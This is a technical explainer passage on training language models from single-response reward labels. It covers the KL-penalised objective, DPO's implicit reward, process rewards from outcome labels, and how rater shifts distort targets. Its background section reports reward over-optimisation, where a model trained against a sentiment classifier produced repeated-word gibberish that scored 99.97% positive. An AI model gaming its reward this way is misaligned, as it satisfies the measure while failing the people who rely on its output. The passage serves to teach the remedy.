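# Training language models on reward labels for single responses, scored against a reference model

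## Background: models, rewards and kinds of feedback

Developers improve a language model partly by training it on judgements of its responses. Often a person compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. But many judgements concern a single response, as when a user clicks a thumbs-up, a rater gives four points out of five, or a program runs the model's code and reports that the tests passed. Each such record contains one prompt, one response and one label, and a family of training methods can use it directly. These methods compare the response's probability under the model being trained with its probability under a frozen copy of the model, and adjust the gap between the two until it agrees with the label.

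### The probability of a whole response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these token probabilities:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

where T is the number of tokens. The product shrinks very quickly. If a response has 100 tokens and each had a probability of one half, the response as a whole has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. For this reason everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

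log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the response above has a log-probability of about −69 nats. This value is a poor measure of quality, since nearly every long response has a very low log-probability. Changes in log-probability are easier to interpret, because adding one nat makes a response about 2.7 times as likely, whatever its length. Small changes to single tokens also add up. If training raises each of the 100 token probabilities from 0.50 to 0.55, the response gains 9.5 nats and becomes almost 14,000 times as likely.

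### Supervised fine-tuning and the reference model

A model trained only on web text continues text and may not answer questions. In an example from Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue with more questions about capitals. Developers usually fix this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good responses and train the model to raise the log-probability of each response. They leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss (the quantity that training reduces).

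Supervised fine-tuning gives an excellent answer and a passable one the same weight. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) expresses each training method's update as a coefficient multiplied by the gradient of a token's log-probability. For supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is 1 for every token of every response. The method makes no use of bad answers, which can only be left out of the dataset.

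The next stage usually uses two copies of the resulting model. One copy, the trained model π_θ, continues to change during training. Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and papers on reinforcement learning call this model the policy. The other copy, the reference model π_ref, stays frozen and is used to measure how far the trained model has moved from it.

### Rewards, and why training needs an anchor

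A reward r(x,y) is a number that rates how well response y answers prompt x. It can come from a person, an automatic check, or a reward model, which is a separate network trained to predict people's judgements. The simplest aim would be to maximize the average reward of the language model's responses.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a model to continue passages of fiction, rewarding it according to a classifier that had learned from Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative. With no other constraint, the model learned to produce strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", even after a passage about an exploding aircraft. The classifier rated these outputs 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for varied outputs still produced gibberish.

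The classifier was trained only on real reviews, so its scores were meaningful for text that resembled reviews but had little meaning for other text. Lambert calls the general pattern over-optimisation, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure levels off and then falls. It can also take milder forms than gibberish. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), who split a set of human preferences in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a language model against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer came with gains on the second.

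The standard remedy is to charge the model for moving away from the reference. The measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = the average, over responses y drawn from π_θ, of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, yes and no. If the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 and the trained model gives 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.51, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, although people often call it one. The direction matters for training because the average runs over the trained model's own responses. The penalty is therefore large when the trained model often produces something the reference model would almost never produce, such as a string of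 repeated adverbs.

The objective behind most of this field puts the two parts together:

maximise over π_θ: (average of r(x,y) over prompts x and responses y drawn from π_θ) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The number β determines "how much reward is needed to justify departing" from the starting model by a given distance (*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, 2022). Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's outputs, then used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and β = 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. One standard deviation of extra reward therefore offsets the penalty for 10 nats of movement at β = 0.1 and about 33 nats at β = 0.03.

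The same objective has a form that applies to one response at a time. Since the KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, subtracting it amounts to replacing each reward r(x,y) with

r(x,y) − β · log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

and the log-ratio in turn splits into one term per token. Implementations use this. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response, while the KL charge falls on every token along the way.

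The best value of β depends on how reliable the reward is. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), lowering β greatly reduced overall performance with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but much less with a 70-billion-parameter one. Scores on one benchmark, AlpacaEval, were highest at the lowest β tried. This is weaker evidence for a low β than it looks, because the reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences and GPT-4 was also the judge on that benchmark.

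*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) explains why the anchor is still needed when the reward is perfectly accurate. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the checker never errs. A model that always repeats one correct answer then earns an average reward of 1, and so does a model that keeps the full variety of correct answers, so reward alone cannot distinguish them.

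Dymetman's toy example has five possible answers, to which the starting model gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three are correct. Dropping the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, a distribution whose KL divergence from the starting model is 0.69 nats. A model that always gives the first answer has a divergence of 2.30 nats. Both models earn the same reward because they give only correct answers, but with β = 0.1 the KL term makes the objective higher for the varied model (0.93) than for the repetitive one (0.77).

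In practice this protection is weaker than in the toy case. Dymetman argues that a real network usually cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly, so a very small β still pushes it towards a handful of correct answers. Some recent work on reasoning models drops the KL term on the grounds that it hinders long chains of reasoning.

### Two formats of feedback

So far the reward has been a given. In practice it has to come from data, which take one of two shapes.

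| | Comparison label | Single-response label |
|---|---|---|
| Record | (prompt, preferred response, rejected response) | (prompt, response, label) |
| In symbols | (x, y_w, y_l) | (x, y, r) |
| Example | two summaries of one article, with a mark on the better | one summary, with a thumbs-up |
| Typical source | paid raters | users' clicks, rating scales, automatic tests |

In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue for single-response feedback mainly because it is more plentiful. Chatbot users normally see one answer at a time, so product logs contain many single responses, whereas comparisons mostly come from paid raters. They add that comparisons get harder to make as models improve, because raters have to tell two strong answers apart.

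The field nevertheless developed mainly around comparisons. In early trials, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, and that in synthetic tests comparisons were almost as useful as scores. According to Lambert, common practice is still to train on rankings and keep ratings as extra information. Developers can also turn ratings into comparisons when they have several rated responses to one prompt. UltraFeedback, for example, paired the highest-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. This isn't possible with a log that has only one response per prompt. A section below covers what a label on a single response does and does not convey.

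To get from comparisons to a reward, most work relies on the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden score and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

P(y_w preferred to y_l, given x) = σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two responses have scores of 2 and 1, the first wins about 73% of the time, the same as if the scores were 102 and 101. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the win probabilities, so the constant cannot be determined from comparisons. This is harmless when training on comparisons, but it becomes the central difficulty when there is no second response to compare against.

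The usual pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps, which Lambert illustrates with figures from OpenAI's InstructGPT, the classic case. The developers first fine-tuned a model on roughly 10,000 demonstrations. They then fitted a reward model to comparisons on 33,000 prompts, choosing parameters that maximised the probability of the observed preferences under the Bradley–Terry model. Finally, the language model generated responses to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), updated the language model under a KL penalty. This last step takes a lot of memory. Wang and colleagues count four networks that must be in memory together: the trained model, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that predicts how much reward to expect. Direct preference optimisation (DPO),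 derived in the next section, removes the separate reward model and the sampling.

### Where the responses come from

Training methods also differ in where their training responses come from. Offline data come from a fixed dataset, whatever its origin. Off-policy data are responses from a different model or from an earlier version of the same one. On-policy data are responses from the current model. "Offline" describes when the data were collected, while the other two terms describe which model produced them, so the categories can overlap. For example, a year-old log of thumbs-up clicks is both offline and off-policy.

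In the strict sense, on-policy responses come from the model's current parameters. Lambert notes that work on preference training also uses the term for responses from the checkpoint where that stage of training began. Those responses are slightly out of date after the first update, and more so after each later one.

Ziegler and colleagues trained language models with two kinds of reward model, one fitted only to the original model's outputs and one refitted to fresh outputs during training. Labellers split evenly between the two resulting language models when the task was to continue a story in a cheerful style. For summaries, labellers preferred the model trained with fresh data on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, although Ziegler and colleagues warn that results varied a good deal from one training run to another.

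A further problem with single-response labels is that the objective above averages over responses the trained model would write, while a log of user feedback contains responses written by some other system. In principle, one can correct for this by weighting each logged response by its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the system that wrote it. Richemond and colleagues reject this correction because these ratios vary wildly. In the earlier example, a modest change to each of 100 tokens produced a ratio of almost 14,000, and one response with that weight would dominate its batch. They also assume that the system that wrote the logged responses is unknown, so the ratio can't be computed.

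One entry in such a log might contain a prompt, a response of 100 tokens with a log-probability of −69 nats, and a thumbs-up. Supervised fine-tuning would keep raising that log-probability, with no point at which the response was likely enough. A comparison would supply a second response to measure against, but this entry has only a label. This leaves the question of how far training should move the model's probability for a response given that label alone.

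## The score: reward as a ratio of two models' probabilities

To turn a label into a target for a response's probability, we need a formula that links rewards to probabilities. The KL-penalised objective provides one, because the model that maximises it for a given reward has an exact formula. Earlier researchers had found that formula, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the reward and built a training method on the result.

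### The best model for a given reward

Take a single prompt x. The objective is to maximise the average, over responses y drawn from a model π, of

r(x,y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation of the average of

log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − r(x,y)/β

Since r/β is the same as log exp(r/β), both terms fit into one logarithm:

log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β))]

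The average of this is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the denominator is not a distribution, because its values over all possible responses do not add up to one. They add up to

Z(x) = sum over all y of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

which is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses. Papers call Z(x) the partition function. Dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

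π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Since log Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference model but not on π, only the KL term matters for training. That term is at its minimum, zero, only when π equals π*, so the best model is π*.

In words, the best model takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales so that everything sums to one. Multiplying the minimised quantity by −β also shows that the original objective equals

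V(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), with V(x) = β · log Z(x)

so V(x) is the highest value the objective can reach on that prompt.

The derivation assumes that the reference model gives every response nonzero probability and that π can be any distribution. A real network can only approximate π*, as Dymetman showed for very small β.

### Solving for the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

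r(x,y) − V(x) = β · log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Replacing π* with the model being trained, π_θ, gives the reference-relative score, β · log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], which many papers call the implicit reward. If the score equals r(x,y) − V(x) for every response, the trained model is the best model for that reward.

The score is β times the change in a response's log-probability since training began. It starts at zero for every response, because the trained model begins as an exact copy of the reference model. The score is positive if the response has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely.

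The trained model's probabilities must sum to one, so the average of exp(score/β) over the reference model's responses is always 1. Raising the scores of some responses therefore lowers the scores of others. A single score can be at most −β · log π_ref(y|x), which it reaches when the trained model gives that response a probability of 1, but it has no lower limit.

Suppose that β = 0.5, that the reward is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, and that on some prompt the reference model gives good responses 40% of its probability. Then

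Z = 0.4 · e² + 0.6 · e⁰ = 0.4 · 7.389 + 0.6 = 3.556

V = 0.5 · log 3.556 = 0.634

| | Good responses | Bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward r | 1 | 0 |
| Total probability under the reference model | 40% | 60% |
| Target score, r − V | +0.366 | −0.634 |
| Factor applied to each response's probability | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Total probability under the best model | 83% | 17% |

The example also shows why the score of a good response cannot equal its reward. A score of 1 would make each good response 7.39 times as likely, giving the good responses a combined probability of 2.96. Subtracting V from each reward makes the probabilities of all responses sum to one.

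If the 100-token response with a thumbs-up answered this prompt, its log-probability should rise by 0.366/0.5 = 0.73 nats, from −69.3 to about −68.6, and then stop. However, computing V required the 40% figure, which a log with one response per prompt does not contain.

Adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the target scores. If the rewards were 101 and 100 instead of 1 and 0, V would be 100.634 and the scores would still be +0.366 and −0.634. Adding any function f(x) of the prompt to the reward multiplies both the numerator of π* and its denominator Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), which cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove that among rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt, exactly one can be written as a score, the one for which V(x) = 0.

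### How DPO cancels the prompt constant

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, uses comparisons, for which the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Each reward equals its score plus V(x), and both responses answer the same prompt, so the subtraction removes V(x):

r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = [score(y_w) + V(x)] − [score(y_l) + V(x)] = score(y_w) − score(y_l)

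The DPO loss is the negative log-probability of the observed preference:

loss = −log σ(score(y_w) − score(y_l))

Computing it takes only the log-probabilities of two responses under two models, with no need to know Z(x).

One step of training moves the parameters in the direction

β · σ(score(y_l) − score(y_w)) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)]

The bracket raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The σ factor in front scales the step. At the start both scores are zero, so σ is 0.5. It drops to 0.27 when the preferred response leads by 1 and to below 0.02 when it leads by 4, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect.

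This weighting seems to matter. Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline that raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones, without the weighting or the reference model. When they asked the resulting model to summarise Reddit posts, it often repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

DPO did well in their tests. In one, models continued film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so they could plot reward against KL divergence for 22 training runs with various methods. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with PPO trained on the true reward. For Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, and human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. The largest models had 6 billion parameters,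 so these early results did not settle how good the method is.

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it does not determine their overall level. Scores of −2 and −3 give the same loss as +0.366 and −0.634, although in the first case both responses have become less likely. A method for single-response labels has to get the level right as well as the gap.

### Quantities that resemble the score

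Several other methods also turn a model's probabilities into something like a reward. The best known are SimPO and ORPO, two alternatives to DPO that don't use a reference model.

| Quantity | Formula | Value before training |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-relative score | β · log(π_θ / π_ref) | 0 for every response |
| Raw log-probability | log π_θ | negative, usually lower for longer responses |
| Length-normalised log-probability (SimPO) | (β/T) · log π_θ | varies between responses |
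| Log-odds (ORPO) | log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the geometric mean of the token probabilities | varies between responses |
| χ² score | β · (π_θ / π_ref − 1) | 0 for every response |

If the starting model gives every token a probability of 0.5, a 10-token response has a raw log-probability of −6.9 and a 100-token response has one of −69.3. The difference is due entirely to length. SimPO's quantity averages over tokens, so it is −0.69β for both. The reference-relative score is zero for both because neither response's probability has changed from its starting value.

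Length can still affect the reference-relative score as training proceeds. If training raises every token's probability to 0.55, the short response scores 0.95β and the long one 9.5β, whereas SimPO's quantity rises by 0.095β for each. Dividing the score by length removes this effect, but the score then no longer corresponds to the KL-penalised objective, so the derivation above no longer applies.

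ORPO uses the odds of a response, which are its length-averaged probability divided by one minus that probability. It adds a term to the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, based on the ratio of the preferred response's odds to the rejected response's odds. SimPO and ORPO both save memory by not using a reference model, but a score of zero then no longer means that the response's probability is unchanged. This matters little when comparing two responses, but a method that uses single labels needs some other baseline for judging whether a response is likely enough.

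The χ² score keeps the reference model but comes from a different penalty. KL divergence belongs to a larger class called f-divergences, each of which averages some function f of the ratio u = π/π_ref over the reference model's responses. As long as every response keeps some probability, repeating the derivation with such a penalty gives

r(x,y) = β · f′(u) + a constant for the prompt

where f′ is the derivative of f. KL divergence corresponds to f(u) = u · log u, whose derivative is log u + 1, and the 1 disappears into the constant. f-DPO applies the same recipe to comparisons with other choices of f.

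For the χ² divergence, f(u) = (u − 1)²/2 and the score is β · (u − 1). In the 40% example, the constant is the reference model's average reward, 0.4. The target scores become +0.6 and −0.4, and good responses rise to 88%, compared with 83% under the logarithmic score. The two scores differ sharply for large changes. When a response becomes 14,000 times as likely and β = 0.1, the logarithmic score is about 0.95 and the χ² score is about 1,400, so only an enormous reward would produce such an increase under the χ² penalty. χPO, another variant of DPO, adds the ratio to its logarithm to get some of the same resistance to large increases. A later section covers experiments that compare types of score, along with the evidence on pairwise and pointwise losses.

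### Does the score make a good reward model?

A trained model and its reference can together rate any response, including ones that neither model generated, so researchers can test the score as a reward model. The natural comparison is with an explicit reward model, which is a language model with one added linear layer that converts its final hidden representation (its internal vector of numbers for the text) into a rating.

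Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the two. They used the same initial language models, comparisons and Bradley–Terry loss, and changed only how the reward was computed. Their main experiment covered six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three random seeds. Accuracy is the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward, so guessing gives 50%.

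| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | new chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | chat responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (maths) | new examples from the same set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

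Razin and colleagues explain the score's weaknesses by its reliance on the exact tokens of a response. To simplify the mathematics, they hold the hidden representations fixed. One training step on a comparison then changes the explicit reward of some other response ȳ to a prompt x̄ by

η · g · ⟨h(x̄,ȳ), h(x,y_w) − h(x,y_l)⟩

Here η is the learning rate, g is a positive weight, h is the hidden representation, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. A response whose representation resembles that of the preferred response gains reward, even if it uses different words.

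For the score, the same step produces a sum over pairs of tokens, one from ȳ and one from a training response. Each pair's coefficient is positive when the tokens are identical but can be negative when they differ and each would be plausible in the other's place. Suppose training raises the probability of "Yes" as the first word of a reply. The probabilities at that position must sum to one, so "Sure" may well become less likely, and a reply that begins with "Sure" would then score lower, even though it means the same thing.

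Razin and colleagues showed an extreme case of this effect in a controlled experiment. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and wrote four replies that agree and four that disagree. They then trained explicit reward models, and models that use the score as their reward, to prefer agreement. Both types ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the score was right only about 2% of the time, so training had in effect taught it to prefer disagreement when the wording was new.

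The larger experiment only partly supports the explanation. The drop from 97% to 52% on a second set of maths problems fits it well. But in the chat setting, paraphrasing and translation lowered the explicit models' results by 8.7 points and the score's by only 4.4. The score was already behind on ordinary test examples, and Razin and colleagues attribute this to new examples having new wording anyway. They leave open why the score did better on maths and code after training on chat.

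They reject other researchers' suggestion that scoring is harder because the same model must also be able to write good responses. Their proof shows that separating correct from incorrect responses by a margin δ need not increase the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.5 the factor is 7.4, so a model that solves a problem once in a billion attempts could learn to separate correct from incorrect responses perfectly while solving the problem only about seven times in a billion.

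To test this, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point of a network exactly once. The score was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. However, the language model used to compute the score never produced a valid route.

A less controlled comparison agrees with the chat results. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO scores 55.4 on average, against 68.0 for a recent explicit reward model of the same size. The two models had different training data, so the difference is not due to the form of the reward alone.

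These findings apply to what the trained model writes as well as to how it rates other models' text. A response's score is also the change in its log-probability, so when the score of a paraphrase of a good answer falls, the trained model becomes less likely to write it. Razin and colleagues used only comparisons between responses, so their numbers do not carry over directly to labels for single responses, but tokens compete at each position in the same way with both kinds of data.

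### Step-level rewards from outcome labels

The score has one convenience that an explicit reward lacks. Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, the score is too:

score(y) = β · log[π_θ(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] + … + β · log[π_θ(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}) / π_ref(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})]

Adding the terms for one line of a mathematical solution gives a rating for that line. Models that rate individual steps are called process reward models, and training them normally requires a label for every step. Human labels are expensive, so a common substitute, Math-Shepherd, labels each step automatically by sampling several continuations from it and checking how many reach the right answer.

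Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train the score on whole solutions marked correct or incorrect, then read the step ratings off the sum. They justify this with an identity. Let q_t be the sum of the first t terms. Then

q_t = β · log(average of exp(score(y)/β) over the reference model's ways of finishing the response)

This holds because exp(score/β) is a product of probability ratios. The ratios for the first t tokens are fixed, and the product of the remaining ratios averages exactly 1 over the reference model's continuations, because the trained model's probabilities sum to one. The formula has the same form as V(x), with the partial response added to the prompt. Its value lies between the average and the maximum score of the possible continuations, closer to the average when β is large and to the maximum when β is small. The reward for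 a step is q at the end of the step minus q at the beginning.

The identity holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. It guarantees that the values of partial responses are consistent with the model's scores for complete ones. Whether those scores reflect correctness depends entirely on the training.

Yuan and colleagues used 33,000 mathematics prompts with eight solutions each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and set β = 0.05. They tried several losses, including DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, and cross-entropy, which treats σ(score) as the predicted probability that a single solution is correct. For testing, they had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the same Llama model and its 70-billion-parameter version each write 4, 16 or 64 solutions per problem. They then used the reward model to select the solution whose lowest-rated step had the highest rating. They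 also tested how well the models used to compute the scores solved problems themselves. KTO, which appears in the table, is a method for binary labels and has its own section below.

| Training loss | Accuracy of the chosen solutions | Accuracy when solving problems directly |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.8% | 45.2% |
| DPO (pairs) | 50.4% | 25.8% |
| Cross-entropy (single labels) | 48.4% | 28.6% |
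| KTO (single labels) | 45.7% | 46.6% |

In the top row, the untrained model ranks solutions by its raw log-probability because its score against itself would always be zero. The same team re-implemented Math-Shepherd on the same prompts. It reached 47.8% for chosen solutions and needed about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. Cross-entropy also worked with only one solution per prompt, which is what a typical feedback log contains. Adding step labels didn't improve the results further, although those labels were noisy estimates.

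The right-hand column shows that the losses that produced the best ratings ruined the model's own ability to solve problems, which matters to anyone who wants a better language model and not just a judge. This fits the result on Hamiltonian cycles, where judging well required no skill in writing. The small β may also have contributed, because at β = 0.05 a score of 1 requires a change of 20 nats, which leaves the model free to move very far from its starting point.

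Yuan and colleagues also found that leaving out the reference model did not reduce the accuracy of the chosen solutions. They suggest that a good step may already be likely under the reference model, in which case dividing by that probability hides the step's quality. Their reference model had already been through preference training, so the finding may not extend to weaker ones.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, which avoids the damage to the language model by keeping the reward model separate. PRIME starts with two copies of one model. In each round, the first copy writes four solutions per problem and an automatic checker marks them. PRIME updates the second copy, the reward model, with cross-entropy on those marks, then uses its score to assign a reward to every token. It then trains the first copy by reinforcement learning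 on both the token rewards and the checker's marks. Since the marks are needed anyway, PRIME can keep updating the reward model as the language model changes, without extra labels.

After 240 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% when the checker's marks were the only reward. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to agents, where a step is an action in an environment. It trains the score with a DPO-type loss on pairs of attempts and uses the previous version of the agent as the reference model.

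Later results for PRIME are more modest. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a slightly different method that uses only the checker's marks. PRIME scored 0.7 and 0.9 points higher on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, but 0.3 and 0.6 points lower on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion. The paper argues that marks on whole solutions give too little information about single steps. If a two-step solution has a total score of 2, the steps could be worth 1 and 1, or 3 and −1, and the loss would be the same. Scoring every possible continuation correctly would rule out the wrong splits, but training covers only a few solutions per problem.

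To fix this, they keep the log-ratio but, at every token, divide the sum so far by the number of tokens and train the result to predict whether the solution will end up correct. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the errors in a solution, this raised the average F1 score (a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms) from 25.4 to 39.1 for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 42.2 to 45.6 for an 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model chose among whole solutions about as well as before (46.8%, up from 46.7%), so a score can rank complete responses well and still misjudge their parts. The retrained score also helped in reinforcement learning with the smaller model. Training on the checker's marks alone gave an average accuracy of 14.5%. Adding step rewards from the ordinary score lowered it to 13.3%, while adding those from the retrained score raised it to 16.3%.

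## What a label on one response says that a comparison does not

A response's target score is its reward minus the prompt constant, r(x,y) − V(x). In practice the reward comes from labels, and different kinds of label give different information about it.

### Kinds of single-response label

| Label | Possible values | What sets the level |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | two | the user's idea of a good enough answer |
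| Rating | usually 1 to 5 or 1 to 7 | the rater's reading of the scale |
| Reward-model score | any real number | the model's training data and loss |
| Share of tests passed | 0 to 1 | the difficulty of the tests |

A thumbs-up places a response above some threshold but doesn't show how far above. A rating gives more detail, but its steps may not be equal. Going from 2 to 3 may take a bigger improvement than going from 4 to 5. The share of tests passed is the most concrete of the four, since it doesn't depend on who runs the tests. But a program that passes 80% of an easy set may be worse than one that passes 50% of a hard set.

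A reward model trained to predict ratings takes the level of its scores from those ratings. A model trained on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss also gives each response a score that looks like a single-response label, but its training data support only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt.

In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) first used a Bradley–Terry-style objective on pairs to train a model that scores generated images on a bounded scale. The scores of preferred images kept rising and those of rejected images kept falling, because a wider gap always improved the objective, even when the order was already right. They switched to an objective that gives no further reward for widening the gap once it passes a set margin.

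### Levels and differences

Suppose that a rater's label for a response is

label = r(x,y) + a + b(x) + noise

where a is the rater's leniency and b(x) is a shift that affects every response to the prompt, for instance because raters mark all medical answers harshly. When one rater compares two responses to one prompt, a and b(x) cancel. Comparisons therefore give information about differences within a prompt and none about the level. For five responses they can determine four independent differences, whereas five single labels give five levels, each with the unknown shifts mixed in.

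The prompt shift would cancel if we could compute V(x) from labels with the same shift, as in the earlier example with rewards of 101 and 100. We can't do that with a log that has one response per prompt, and if a method takes V(x) from elsewhere, the shift stays in the target. Differences in leniency also stay in the target when different raters label different responses. An uncorrected shift of s changes the target log-probability by s/β, so at β = 0.1 a rater who marks everything 0.2 too low makes each response's target probability 7.4 times smaller.

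Labels can vary more between prompts than between responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in its scores. The scores correlated at 0.47 with a set of reference labels overall, but at only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Three of the four responses came from the same 70-billion-parameter model, so the 74% might be lower with more varied responses. Still, in data like these, most of the variation in the labels carries no information about which response to a prompt is better.

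### Four hard cases

The 40% example from the previous section gave targets of +0.366 for a good response and −0.634 for a bad one. The table shows them next to the information in a comparison.

| Two responses | Targets from single labels | Information from a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One good, one bad | +0.366 and −0.634 | one is better |
| Both good | +0.366 and +0.366 | one is better |
| Both bad | −0.634 and −0.634 | one is better |

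One answer in a comparison has to lose, even when both are good. If many raters compared them, the votes would split about evenly and the fitted gap would be close to zero. But most datasets have only one verdict per pair, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) study an idealised case where no response appears in more than one pair and the model can set each response's probability freely. They prove that every optimum of the DPO loss then gives the losing responses zero probability, however good they are, and that β affects only how quickly training gets there.

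*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models as judges on such pairs. The models scored two strong answers to each of 29 tasks, giving averages of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and then compared each pair 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair, and for 28% of the tasks the figure was above 20%. So the judges usually had a stable favourite even though their scores barely separated the answers. The study is small, and a stable favourite could reflect either a slight difference in quality or a consistent bias.

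When both answers are bad, a comparison still favors the less bad one. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so it doesn't require the winner to become less likely along with the loser. The same proof by Fisch and colleagues shows that the winner needs only a nonzero probability at the optimum, so nearly all the probability can move to responses that nobody has labelled.

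In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each of two responses on a five-point scale, then chose how much better one was than the other. They could not declare a tie, but they could mark both responses as invalid. The final dataset leaves those judgements out. This avoids a false winner but discards the information that both responses were bad, which two low ratings would have kept.

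A comparison can show differences between responses that a five-point scale is too coarse to capture. Among pairs with the same helpfulness rating in this dataset, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases.

In the last case, one rater is stricter than the other. Suppose the lenient rater would give answer A a 7 and answer B a 6, while the strict rater would give them a 5 and a 4, so both prefer A. If the strict rater sees only A and the lenient rater sees only B, the labels put B ahead by a point. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found a similar gap between people and GPT-3.5. People often gave the top mark of 7, which GPT-3.5 gave to fewer than 5% of the same responses.

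### The label and the loss are separate choices

It is easy to assume that single labels require a pointwise loss and comparisons a pairwise one. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey, treats judging responses and turning the judgements into training signals as two separate stages. All four combinations exist:

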